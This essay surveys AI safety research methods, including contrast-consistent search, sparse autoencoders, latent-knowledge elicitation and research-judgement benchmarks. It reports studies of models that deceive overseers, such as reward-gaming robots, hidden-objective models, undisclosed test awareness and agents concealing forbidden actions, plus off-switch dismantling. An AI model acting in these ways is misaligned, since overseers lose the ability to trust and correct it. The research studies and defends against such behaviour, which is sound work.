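Mathematicians often reduce one problem to another, and this can be progress even when the second problem looks harder. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that Fermat's Last Theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a type of equation that many mathematicians were already studying. The conjecture covered far more than Fermat's problem and seemed out of reach to many of them. But Ribet's result connected the theorem to a field with powerful tools, and in the 1990s Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, proved enough of the conjecture to settle the theorem.

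Engineers who need to plan a timetable or check a chip design often translate the task into a standard logic problem and give it to a general-purpose solver. This lets them use decades of other people's work on that one problem, though it doesn't remove the difficulty.

Russell made a similar argument against the complaint that assistance games only push the problem up a level. He argued that if someone asks for the square root of a trillion-digit number, writing down an algorithm and proving it correct is an advance over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a rule for learning human preferences was almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves.

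The comparison supports working on such rules, but a square root is unusually easy to check, because anyone can multiply it by itself. Nobody has a comparable check for a claim about what a person really wants. Assistance games come close in Minecraft, where researchers know which house the player is trying to build, and automated researchers have benchmarks for ten known problems. Both reductions work where a separate check exists, and people can extend them by building more checks.

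Christiano thought the easy version of goal inference was still hard, but he called the approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety. Researchers can start on it with existing systems, and it gives a fairly clear sign of whether their ability to control AI is falling behind their ability to build it. Reducing problem A to problem B misleads people only if they count A as solved while B is still open. Mathematicians avoided that mistake with Fermat's Last Theorem, treating it as unproved until Wiles had finished.

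## Warning signs and how early they could be seen

Critics took about five years to establish the main faults of utility indifference, one year for contrast-consistent search (CCS), and a year and a half for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Yet anyone could have run some of the most damaging tests on the day the method came out.

| | Utility indifference | CCS | SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication | 2010 | December 2022 | September 2023 |
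| First serious objection | 2010, from readers of Armstrong's forum post | Soon after publication, from a blogger | 2024, from Chanin and colleagues |
| Decisive tests | 2015 | March to December 2023 | 2025 |
| Who made them | Soares and colleagues, with Armstrong among them | Fabien Roger, Scott Emmons and a Google DeepMind team | The AxBench team, Kantamneni and colleagues, and a Google DeepMind team |
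| What they needed | Worked examples and short proofs | Untrained probes, some division, a short proof, and experiments on three language models | Hundreds of concepts, 113 datasets and SAEs that other groups had published |

"Decisive" means only that the test should have changed what a well-informed reader expected from the method. None of these tests refuted the original theorem or accuracy figures.

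### What people knew at the start

The five-year gap for utility indifference makes the critics look slower than they were, because the 2015 formula and its failures appeared in the same paper. But the failure over successors didn't depend on anything discovered after 2010. Armstrong had already seen that an indifferent AI might dismantle its off switch for raw materials, which is a small version of the same problem. A list of requirements seems to have been missing. The failure is a conflict between two of the five conditions, and such a conflict is hard to notice until somebody has written both down.

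The main warning about CCS came a year before the method. In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues considered checking a reporter's answers for consistency, and warned that a bad reporter could learn to look consistent too. One example is their human simulator, a reporter that copies a person's opinions. A person who is 90% sure that the diamond is safe is also 10% sure that it is gone, so the human simulator passes the test that CCS applies. Burns and colleagues hoped that a language model would contain few features that mimic human opinion in this way. This was reasonable to investigate, but their paper didn't count those features.

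A blogger who reviewed the preprint when it was new raised several of the objections that later mattered. One was that language models are good at role-play, so they might contain hundreds of truth-like features, one for each viewpoint they can imitate, instead of the two or three that Burns expected. Another was that the experiments scored the probes against the correct answers, which measures a model's knowledge only if the model believes what is true.

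The blogger also worked out how a feature unrelated to truth could survive normalisation. Suppose that in nine pairs out of ten, one activation is 1 for the text ending in "Yes" and −1 for the text ending in "No", and that in the tenth pair the values are reversed. The "Yes" texts average 0.8, so normalisation leaves 0.2 in the first nine pairs and −1.8 in the tenth. The "No" texts average −0.8, which leaves −0.2 and 1.8. The two texts in every pair still have opposite signs, so a probe with a large enough weight can get a loss near zero by answering yes to nine questions out of ten, whatever the questions are.

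Burns replied by email that the method seemed to work in practice and did not seem to find odd features like this one. The blogger accepted that and thought the problem might not matter much. About a year later, Farquhar and colleagues added a stray word to each text and got probes that detected the word. The blogger could have tried a similar test by editing the prompts and rerunning CCS.

The developers of SAEs stated the most important gap themselves. Templeton and colleagues wrote in May 2024 that they had not rigorously compared their latents with other ways of steering a model, and AxBench made that comparison the next year. Bricken and colleagues' 2023 paper also contained what looks like an early example of a less obvious problem, feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues explained in 2024. The Arabic latent in the 2023 paper missed a common prefix, but at the time this was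 one odd detail in a very long paper.

In each case, the researchers had disclosed at least one of the weaknesses that later counted against the result. They were more open about uses they had not tried than about whether their explanation was right. For example, Burns and colleagues said plainly that they had not tested CCS on models that lie, but they did not ask how well a probe with random weights would do.

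### Five signs and a cheap test for each

Five weaknesses recur in these cases, and a reader could look for them in a new paper.

| Sign | Cheapest test |
|---|---|
| Many wrong answers also meet the criterion for success | Construct a wrong answer that meets it |
| The authors credit an ingredient that they never removed | Remove it and run the method again |
| A stand-in score improves while nobody tries the intended use | Try one real task, against the simplest method that could do it |
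| The method meets one requirement by ignoring another | List all the requirements and score them together |
| Later papers describe the result more strongly than the original did | Read the passage they cite |

Constructing a wrong answer often takes no computer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which had published the report on latent knowledge, invited proposals for solving the problem and looked for a counterexample to each. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample to one of ARC's own suggestions, which was to penalise reporters that give consistent answers with many predictors. The reason for the penalty was that a human simulator needs to know only what a person would see, so it should work with many different predictors, while a direct translator depends on the workings of one.

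The counterexample is a bad reporter that checks whether it is attached to a particular predictor and behaves inconsistently if it isn't. It avoids the penalty for working with many predictors but is still a human simulator when attached to that predictor. Two entrants suggested also penalising any reporter that could easily be modified to work with many predictors. The Alignment Research Center replied that a scrambled version of the bad reporter would escape that penalty too.

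Like the theorems about CCS, such a counterexample shows that a bad solution exists but not that training would find it. Researchers can still use it to decide which experiment to run next. Writing down a method's assumptions can also help. Laurito and colleagues did this for CCS, which removes the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair and implicitly relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. Stating the assumption this way makes it easier to see how to test it, by adding a difference more prominent than knowledge.

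Testing a method with one ingredient removed can take even less work. In May 2023, Emmons used only figures from the original CCS paper to point out that two methods without its special loss function scored almost as well. Many readers had missed this. One of them later wrote that most of their hope for CCS had rested on building the properties of truth into the loss, and that Emmons's short post did the most to reduce that hope. A comparison on a single model can mislead, though. The loss function made a large difference on the model T0, so anyone who had tested only T0 would have concluded that the loss function was essential.

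Testing a method on its intended use takes more work, because someone has to collect realistic data. Google DeepMind's test of SAEs on harmful requests used about 4,000 examples and a linear probe, which is still much less work than training large SAEs. But a quick version of this test can mislead, as it did when Kantamneni and colleagues at first gave the whole text to the SAE probes but not to the baseline. A negative result in 2023 might not have settled much either, because only small models had SAEs then and supporters could have answered that the method needed scale.

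This test wasn't available for CCS because Burns and colleagues knew of no suitable model that lies. A reader can note, without blaming them, that nobody has tried the intended use.

Scoring requirements together would have exposed the heavy-machinery problem, in which an indifferent agent gives up an orderly shutdown for a tiny gain in its normal task. One example with two options is enough to test for this, if one option is slightly better on the requirement the method meets and much worse on another. AxBench builds this kind of check into its scoring by using a harmonic mean, but most demonstrations that steer a model towards a single topic don't include one.

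A reader of *The Off-Switch Game* who wondered whether utility indifference made agents corrigible could have found the answer in minutes in the abstract of the cited 2015 paper, which described the problem as open. Titles and headings are also worth checking against the text, since the title of the CCS paper makes a stronger claim than its abstract does.

### False alarms

This list of warning signs comes from three results that were later discounted, and results that are still well regarded may show the same signs. How much weight a sign deserves depends on how often it appears in each group. Suppose that 30 of 100 celebrated results will later be discounted, and that a sign appears in 90% of those and 60% of the others. It then appears in 27 results that will be discounted and 42 that won't, so seeing it raises the chance that a result will be discounted from 30% to 27/69, or about 39%.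 These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

At least one very successful result showed several of the signs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained agents without giving them a written goal. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices with the formula

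P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Here R_A and R_B are the total rewards the model assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The agent then learned to maximize this predicted reward.

People can approve of wrong answers. In OpenAI's announcement of its work on learning from human preferences, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The experiments also used video games and simulated robots, which were far simpler than the advanced systems that motivated the research. A sceptic relying on these warning signs could have predicted that the method would achieve little.

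Reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard way to train chatbots. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train language models to follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The 2017 paper differed from the discounted results in two ways. It tested its method with each component removed in turn and reported the results, including that its rule for choosing which clips to show people made performance worse on some tasks. Developers also had an immediate use for which human approval was close to what they wanted, since a chatbot whose answers people like is already a good product. A probe that finds the most prominent feature in a dataset, by contrast, may be no use for finding beliefs.

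The sceptic would have been partly right, because many researchers, including Leike, expect human feedback to fail on work that people can't evaluate. The warning signs were misleading about human feedback as a training method, but they were a good reason to doubt that it could be used to supervise systems more capable than people. Such signs seem more useful for predicting which claims about a method will be scaled back than for deciding which methods to abandon.

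Linear probes are another check on the list of warning signs. They also show the sign about wrong answers, since a probe can score well by detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Yet the tests that lowered the reputation of SAEs raised that of probes. A plain linear probe beat the SAEs at detecting harmful requests in DeepMind's tests and at detecting concepts in AxBench. Baselines would be poorer evidence if they only ever damaged the reputation of the methods tested.

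### How well people and models judge research in advance

Warning signs are useful only if someone can recognize them before a field has spent a year on an idea. TASTE, a benchmark that Baig and colleagues published in August 2026, comes closest to measuring that skill. It has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. In each pair, one experienced researcher had strongly preferred one of the proposals, and the task is to identify which.

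Other researchers' scores matched these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 attempts out of 20, so Fable 5 barely beat chance, and no other model clearly beat it. Some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs, which makes the scores less certain than they would be with 92 separate questions.

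Baig and colleagues identified some reasons for the low scores. Reversing the order of two proposals changed models' probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. *TASTE: Can AI Models Judge AI Safety Research Proposals?*, the forum post that introduced the benchmark, adds that Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions.

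A commenter on that post objected that the comparison favoured people. The researchers had discussed the proposals in pairs and revised their scores, but the models had not, and before those discussions the researchers agreed barely more often than chance. One of the benchmark's authors accepted that it would be fairer to say models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. TASTE therefore shows little about how well people or models could do with a week and access to a library.

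The recorded discussions show why experts disagree. In 17% of cases one expert had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which talking can fix. In 23% they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. Disagreements about CCS and SAEs were largely about whether the techniques would carry over, and it took experiments to settle them.

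TASTE also can't show whether the researchers' preferences were right, because nobody carried out the proposals. A panel in early 2023 might well have agreed, with strong confidence, that extensions of CCS were worth pursuing. Benchmarks that use later events have a similar weakness. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by citation velocity, the number of citations they gain per unit of time. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from the literature available in 2025 and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Both benchmarks reward agreement with a field's interests, and a field can be interested in a result that is later discounted, so CCS would probably have scored well on either.

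Models do much better when the problem is fixed and the outcome is measurable. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Models were scored by how much computing they needed to match the best human expert on each problem, with a multiplier of 2 for needing half as much. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per attempt.

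Most of the quick tests in the list are closer to these problems than to the ones in TASTE. Comparing CCS with an untrained probe has a clear procedure and a numerical result, and a model could probably have proposed and run the comparison within hours of reading the paper. It is much less clear that a model or a panel of researchers could have judged in advance how much the result should lower expectations for the method.

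## Whether the discounting went too far

A test can show that a method does less than people hoped without showing how much less. Discounting goes too far when it puts the estimate of a method below what all the evidence supports. Suppose a lie detector is right on 90% of trivia questions but only 55% of medical ones. Someone who concludes from the medical questions that it would be useless on trivia has discounted it too far.

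### How estimates fall too far

It is a mistake to treat a tool's failure at one task as failure at all of them, and the mistake is especially tempting when only the failed task has a clear score. Detecting a named concept in labelled texts produces a clear score, but there is no agreed way to score how well a tool helps people notice something they weren't looking for.

People can also judge a result against a goal its authors never set. Some defenders of utility indifference think this happened to it, because the method was meant to stop an agent from fighting over its shutdown button and critics faulted it for many other things. This complaint carries less weight when a result's promoters set the goal. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had not shown any of their latents to be useful for safety, but Anthropic's announcement of the work raised the prospect of monitoring AI systems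 for deception. After that, it was fair to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on safety tasks.

A third mistake is to abandon a whole research direction because its first method failed. How far to lower the estimate for the direction depends mostly on why the method failed. Suppose a direction contains ten possible methods, each with an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the first fails, the chance that at least one of the other nine works is 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%, so the estimate should change little. But if the first method failed for a reason that applies equally to the others, the chance could fall almost to zero.

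### What the critics of contrast-consistent search predicted

In their 2023 poll, Farquhar and colleagues were over 95% confident that contrast-consistent search (CCS) was unlikely to help directly with alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for the wider family of methods. Their view of the wider family was pessimistic, but it left substantial room for a later method to succeed.

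They did think the later methods would share a flaw. A very capable model would probably represent the beliefs of many other agents, human or not. For instance, when it considers whether it might be wrong about something, it may represent an agent just like itself that holds the opposite view. That agent's beliefs would be as consistent as the model's own, so a consistency test could not tell the two sets apart.

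Farquhar and colleagues also distinguished more ordinary cases from the worst case, in which a bad reporter is good at looking consistent. They thought fully solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge was somewhere between "very very difficult" and "approximately impossible", though they mostly agreed that partial solutions were hard but possible. They added that in many ordinary cases researchers could probably just use labels.

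They listed three findings that would make them substantially more hopeful about unsupervised methods:

- evidence from inside a network that an agent stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents it simulates
- an unsupervised loss function whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the agent's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether that knowledge is among the features a method has found

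These conditions make it possible to compare the forecast with what happened next.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

To test whether a probe can recover knowledge that a model's answers hide, researchers need a model that has learned the correct answer but gives a different one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built 96 such models for *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023) by training eight language models on each of 12 tasks. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contained Bob. In the addition task, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so a model given a prompt with Bob's name should call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

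In the main test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, then tried them on the hardest quarter, with Bob's name instead. This resembles the situation that worries alignment researchers, where people can check a model's answers only on easy questions and the model may mislead them on hard ones.

The score was the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

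(probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Probes trained to predict Bob's answers set the floor, an average AUC of 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers with Alice in the prompt set the ceiling, 0.87.

| Method, applied to contrast pairs | Trained on | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 75% |
| Difference in means | Alice's easy questions, with labels | 72% |
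| CCS | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | Alice's easy questions | 54% |
| PCA | All questions | 36% |
| CCS | All questions | 15% |

(CCS and PCA used labels only to decide which of their two groups was the true one.)

The supervised results are good news for the larger project. The models' activations still encoded the correct answer when their output followed Bob's mistake, and a simple probe trained on easy questions could recover much of this information. Mallen and colleagues found it most reliably in the middle layers. They also built a detector that learned the probes' normal outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUC of 0.95.

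The results are much worse for CCS. Its 54% came from training only on questions the model was answering honestly, which someone has to pick out. With all the questions mixed together, as its inventors intended, CCS recovered 15%, equivalent to an AUC of about 0.58. This is roughly what the critics would have expected, because Bob's mistakes are as consistent as the right answers.

The experiment probably makes every method look somewhat better than it is. The researchers taught the models Bob's mistakes with light extra training that left most of the original network unchanged. A model that had learned to mislead people over its whole training might store information in a way that is harder to access.

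### Labels that predict one another

A different kind of unsupervised method did much better in 2025. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the model, then trains the model on them. It doesn't use a probe. Collin Burns, who had led the work on CCS, and Fabien Roger, one of its first critics, are both coauthors of the paper.

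ICM gives each possible set of labels a score:

U = α × Σ log P(label i | question i, all the other labelled questions) − contradictions

The sum measures how well the model can predict each label from the others, and α sets how much this counts compared with contradictions. Suppose the model must label four maths solutions true or false, and α is 1. If the labels follow an idea the model understands, such as correctness, it might give each label a probability of 0.9, and the sum is 4 × ln 0.9, or about −0.42. If they follow no pattern, it can only guess, and the sum is 4 × ln 0.5, or about −2.77.

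Marking all four solutions true would also make the labels easy to guess, so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as marking two solutions true when they reach different answers to the same problem.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one gradually. It starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a question, gives it the label the model finds most likely, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score improves. To avoid getting stuck on early mistakes, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search goes on.

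With Llama 3 models, ICM matched training on the correct labels at judging solutions to maths problems and spotting common misconceptions. It beat training on crowdworkers' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers. Wen and colleagues at first thought the results were too good to be true, so they reran the method on files with the labels removed, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

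Language models are much better than people at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. On this task, five human annotators averaged 60%, while ICM reached 80%, as high as training on the correct answers.

Finally, they used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them with no human labels, and used that reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The reward model for Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as well on average as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, rating it higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. The similar averages show that the two assistants met an existing standard about equally well, but they are little evidence about answers that no existing standard can assess.

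This practical success was unlikely but not surprising, given the critics' 70% figure. ICM also uses more information than CCS, because its score depends on both the model's understanding of the task and a rule about contradictions.

### Where the identification problem returned

Wen and colleagues also designed a task to defeat their own method. They built pairs of poems and labeled the one that mentioned the sun as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. The model did not associate mentions of the sun with better poetry, so other labels fitted together better than the ones the researchers wanted.

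That failure is harmless, since no method could have inferred what the researchers had in mind, but it shows what ICM selects for. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work. It treats coherence as the joint likelihood of all a model's answers, so the most coherent set of answers is also the one with the shortest description, given what the model learned in its original training. Preferring short descriptions protects against overfitting. But if a model learned from human writing, a popular mistake may have as short a description as the truth, and the theory then gives no reason to expect the most coherent answers to contain the truth rather than the mistake.

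Canavan and colleagues, again including Roger, tested this worry on CCS, PCA and several other methods, including bootstrapped prompting, in which a model labels a set of examples, then labels them again with its earlier labels in the prompt. Earlier work had often found these labels about as accurate as ICM's, with much less computation. The methods lost accuracy on maths problems when the solutions also differed in whether they agreed with the user, and most followed political leaning instead of truth when judging political statements. On a set of online comments that could be classified by toxicity or by sexual content, methods tended to pick out toxicity, which was more prominent, even when the prompt clearly specified sexual content.

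Another test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method should be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. Many methods were at least as confident about the politics, and bootstrapped prompting marked every politically liberal answer correct. The artificial mixture was part of the problem, since some methods had just learned to tell maths from politics.

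In a more realistic test, the methods had to rank malicious sequences of computer commands below safe ones. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The unsupervised methods did badly even when trained on the balanced set, partly because they picked up features such as answer length, and they often did worse with the unbalanced ones.

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many probes, in the hope that at least some of them tracked the truth. The second used a few labelled easy questions alongside the unlabelled hard ones, for example by training one probe on both the CCS loss and an ordinary supervised loss. Combining probes found with PCA avoided the political feature in one dataset but not toxicity in the other. Neither remedy worked reliably on all the tests.

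So the identification problem did return. ICM is much better at drawing out a concept that a model already understands and that the prompt makes prominent. But suppose someone wants to know whether an AI is breaking the law in ways people can't see. They have no labels to check whether the method found that concept or a similar one, and they could keep trusting a wrong answer until something went badly wrong.

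CCS also remains in use. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied it to 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. They paired harmful statements about groups of people with harmless opposites and measured how often a CCS probe accepted both or rejected both. If the probe gives the harmless statement a probability of 0.85 and the harmful one 0.88, their contradiction index is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or about 0.77. If the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.14, the index is about 0.20.

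Sadiekh and colleagues also replaced the word "not" with a meaningless string, which made the scores worse for models that had separated the statements well. This useful control suggests that the probes respond to the effect of the negation. It can't show that they measure belief, because harmful and harmless statements also differ in tone and in how acceptable people find them. Sadiekh and colleagues describe the probes as revealing latent beliefs, the interpretation that the 2023 experiments had undermined.

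None of this work contradicts the critics' 95% estimate for CCS. Their 70% estimate for the wider family now looks somewhat too high if helping to train an assistant counts as direct help, but about right for finding out what a model believes when nobody can check. None of the three findings they listed has clearly appeared, though Mallen and colleagues' models are a step toward the first. People who took the failure of CCS to mean that training without labels had no future went too far.

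### Finding concepts nobody had named

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, make the most developed case that people discounted sparse autoencoders (SAEs) too heavily. In the tests SAEs failed, such as detecting mentions of a basketball player or steering a model towards a topic, researchers already had a concept and wanted to use it. SAEs had done better when researchers were looking for the concept itself. A concept is unknown in the paper's sense if a researcher can't name it in advance as the answer to a question. Surprise is a familiar concept, for example, but it is unknown in this sense to someone who doesn't yet know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

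Their best evidence comes from a method they developed themselves for generating hypotheses about text. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, keeps the latents that best predict how many people clicked, and has a language model describe each one. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests attract more readers. The researchers compared this method with using the representations without an SAE, asking a language model directly, sorting the texts into topics, and counting short phrases. The comparison was fair to these simpler methods, and the SAE version produced more statistically significant hypotheses, which human raters also found more helpful.

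They also cite Anthropic's 2025 work on how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. After a first line ending in "grab it", and before the model began the second line, latents were active for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word that later ended the couplet. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and experiments that changed the latents supported this. A probe for "rabbit" could have found this too, but someone would have had to think of training one.

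Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's errors matter less in discovery than in detection. Once an SAE has suggested that protest headlines attract readers, researchers can label the headlines directly and test the idea without using the latent again. The test still works if the latent misses a third of the protest headlines, whereas a detector with the same fault would miss a third of what it was meant to catch.

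This answers the objection about unreliable latents but not the one about missing ones. If no latent represents a concept, the method never produces a hypothesis about it, and later checks can't reveal the gap. A social scientist who overlooks one cause of clicks has still learned something from the others, but an auditor who finds no dangerous behaviour may wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

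The division between known and unknown concepts is also less clear than it sounds. Some SAE latents revealed accidental patterns in Kantamneni and colleagues' data. These were discoveries, since nobody had been looking for punctuation, but an ordinary probe revealed the same pattern. Smith and colleagues cite this example when they concede that, given more time, they could plausibly have debugged their own data without SAEs. Peng and colleagues, meanwhile, acknowledge that SAEs have had increasingly positive results on known concepts, including removing concepts from image generators. Their argument still establishes that an SAE's failure at probing is weak evidence about its usefulness for discovery.

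### Audits, personas and refusals

Two well-known uses of SAEs from 2025 fit the same pattern. In one, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the reward models that score AI answers. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, prompts designed to expose bad behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed.

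Smith and colleagues, whose results on harmful requests were discouraging, said they were most excited about using SAEs for this kind of investigation. But the audit doesn't show that the SAE was necessary. The successful teams had several advantages over the one that failed, and someone who can search the training data may find the objective there without an SAE. Measuring the SAE's contribution would require teams with all the same advantages except the SAE.

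In the other use, OpenAI studied why training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Its researchers compared SAE latents before and after such training and found several that seemed to represent misaligned characters. One, for a toxic persona, had the strongest influence on the bad behaviour and helped predict which models would show it.

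Researchers could have done part of this with a difference in means, by subtracting the original model's average activations from the misbehaving model's and looking at which texts best match the resulting direction. But that would have given them only one direction, whereas the SAE separated several characters. The SAE's advantage here is that it suggested an explanation, and a probe might have been enough if the goal were only to detect the misbehaviour.

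Steering results have also improved since AxBench. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When a sentence before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to cause harm, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%. The researchers traced this to an interaction between features that detect harm and features for refusal, which drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%.

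The features came from a crosscoder, a close relative of the SAE. The result is much more precise than making a model talk about a bridge, since the researchers predicted which feature was responsible and changed a specific behaviour by suppressing it. A refusal direction calculated from the difference between refused and answered questions might restore the accuracy equally well, though it wouldn't explain how harm and refusal interact. Choosing the right feature clearly matters. Peng and colleagues cite positive results by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), who argue that SAEs are good for steering if researchers do this. According to the title of a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for May 2026, a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model.

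### The pragmatic turn

The argument over SAEs became part of a larger one about what interpretability research, the study of how networks work inside, should try to achieve. The ambitious goal is to break a network into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. A complete dictionary of latents would have been a large step towards that.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others on Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had moved away from this goal over the previous year. They now try to solve specific problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI, choose ones where their skills give them an advantage, and measure progress with experiments. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited an influential example, Anthropic's study of how Claude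 Sonnet 4.5 recognises that it is being tested.

The team's experience with SAEs was part of the case for this change. Smith and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious ends, they should already make something new possible. They knew of few successes with clear comparisons, and those mostly involved niche tasks or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern programmers use to search text).

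A supporter of ambitious research could reply that basic science often takes longer than that to produce useful results, and that requiring quick results would mean dropping some methods just before they worked. Smith and colleagues partly accepted this, writing that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. They still considered work on SAEs valuable if it studied the limits of SAEs instead of trying to improve reconstruction slightly. They were moving one team's effort to other work, and it's hard to say that this went too far.

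Anthropic, which had done more than anyone to promote SAEs, has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on 3 December that the team had mainly tried to understand networks fully by decomposing them. The team now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to new research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

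Lindsey attributes the change to new needs, not to disappointment with a method. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring only what they write may miss more. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team is therefore focusing on misbehaviour that models don't mention and on the causes of unwanted behaviour.

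Anthropic still uses SAEs. Its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 calls them a "valuable tool" and introduces a new variety, the turn-averaged SAE. But Anthropic now uses other methods alongside them. One is the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear calculation per layer to read out the concepts that a model represents there. The October 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version.

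A more radical alternative replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. As with an SAE, the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward explanations for being true or even readable. Subhash Kantamneni, the second author, had led the 113-dataset comparison that SAEs lost.

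Anthropic used the new method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was taking a test but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents given the method's descriptions outperformed the baselines. SAEs lacked this kind of test when they first became popular. As with other verbalisers, the method's descriptions may include invented details or merely repeat the input text.

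### An ambitious programme without sparse autoencoders

Some researchers who think SAEs were a detour still pursue the ambitious goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that people can read most neurons directly. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, including an image model that appeared to store a car across several unrelated dog neurons, and now thinks the researchers misread it. If the network were storing the car there, a later part of the network would have to read that combination back out, and none does.

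As an alternative to superposition, Cammarata proposes that a neuron starts with one function and expands into related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end of this process might think the neuron's functions were unrelated and assigned at random.

According to the essay, the messy neurons in the old image classifier InceptionV1 had a different cause, which was that its design made the later layers hard to train. After changes that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained.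 By contrast, when Bricken and colleagues rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median score was 0.

These figures depend on judgement. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job varies with how much weight a rater gives to weak activations and with what counts as one thing. Heressents the essay as a working hypothesis. The 2023 comparison also used a far smaller model and weaker tools. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more systematic tests and concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. It includes random directions as a baseline, a comparison that researchers made late in the history of both CCS and SAEs.

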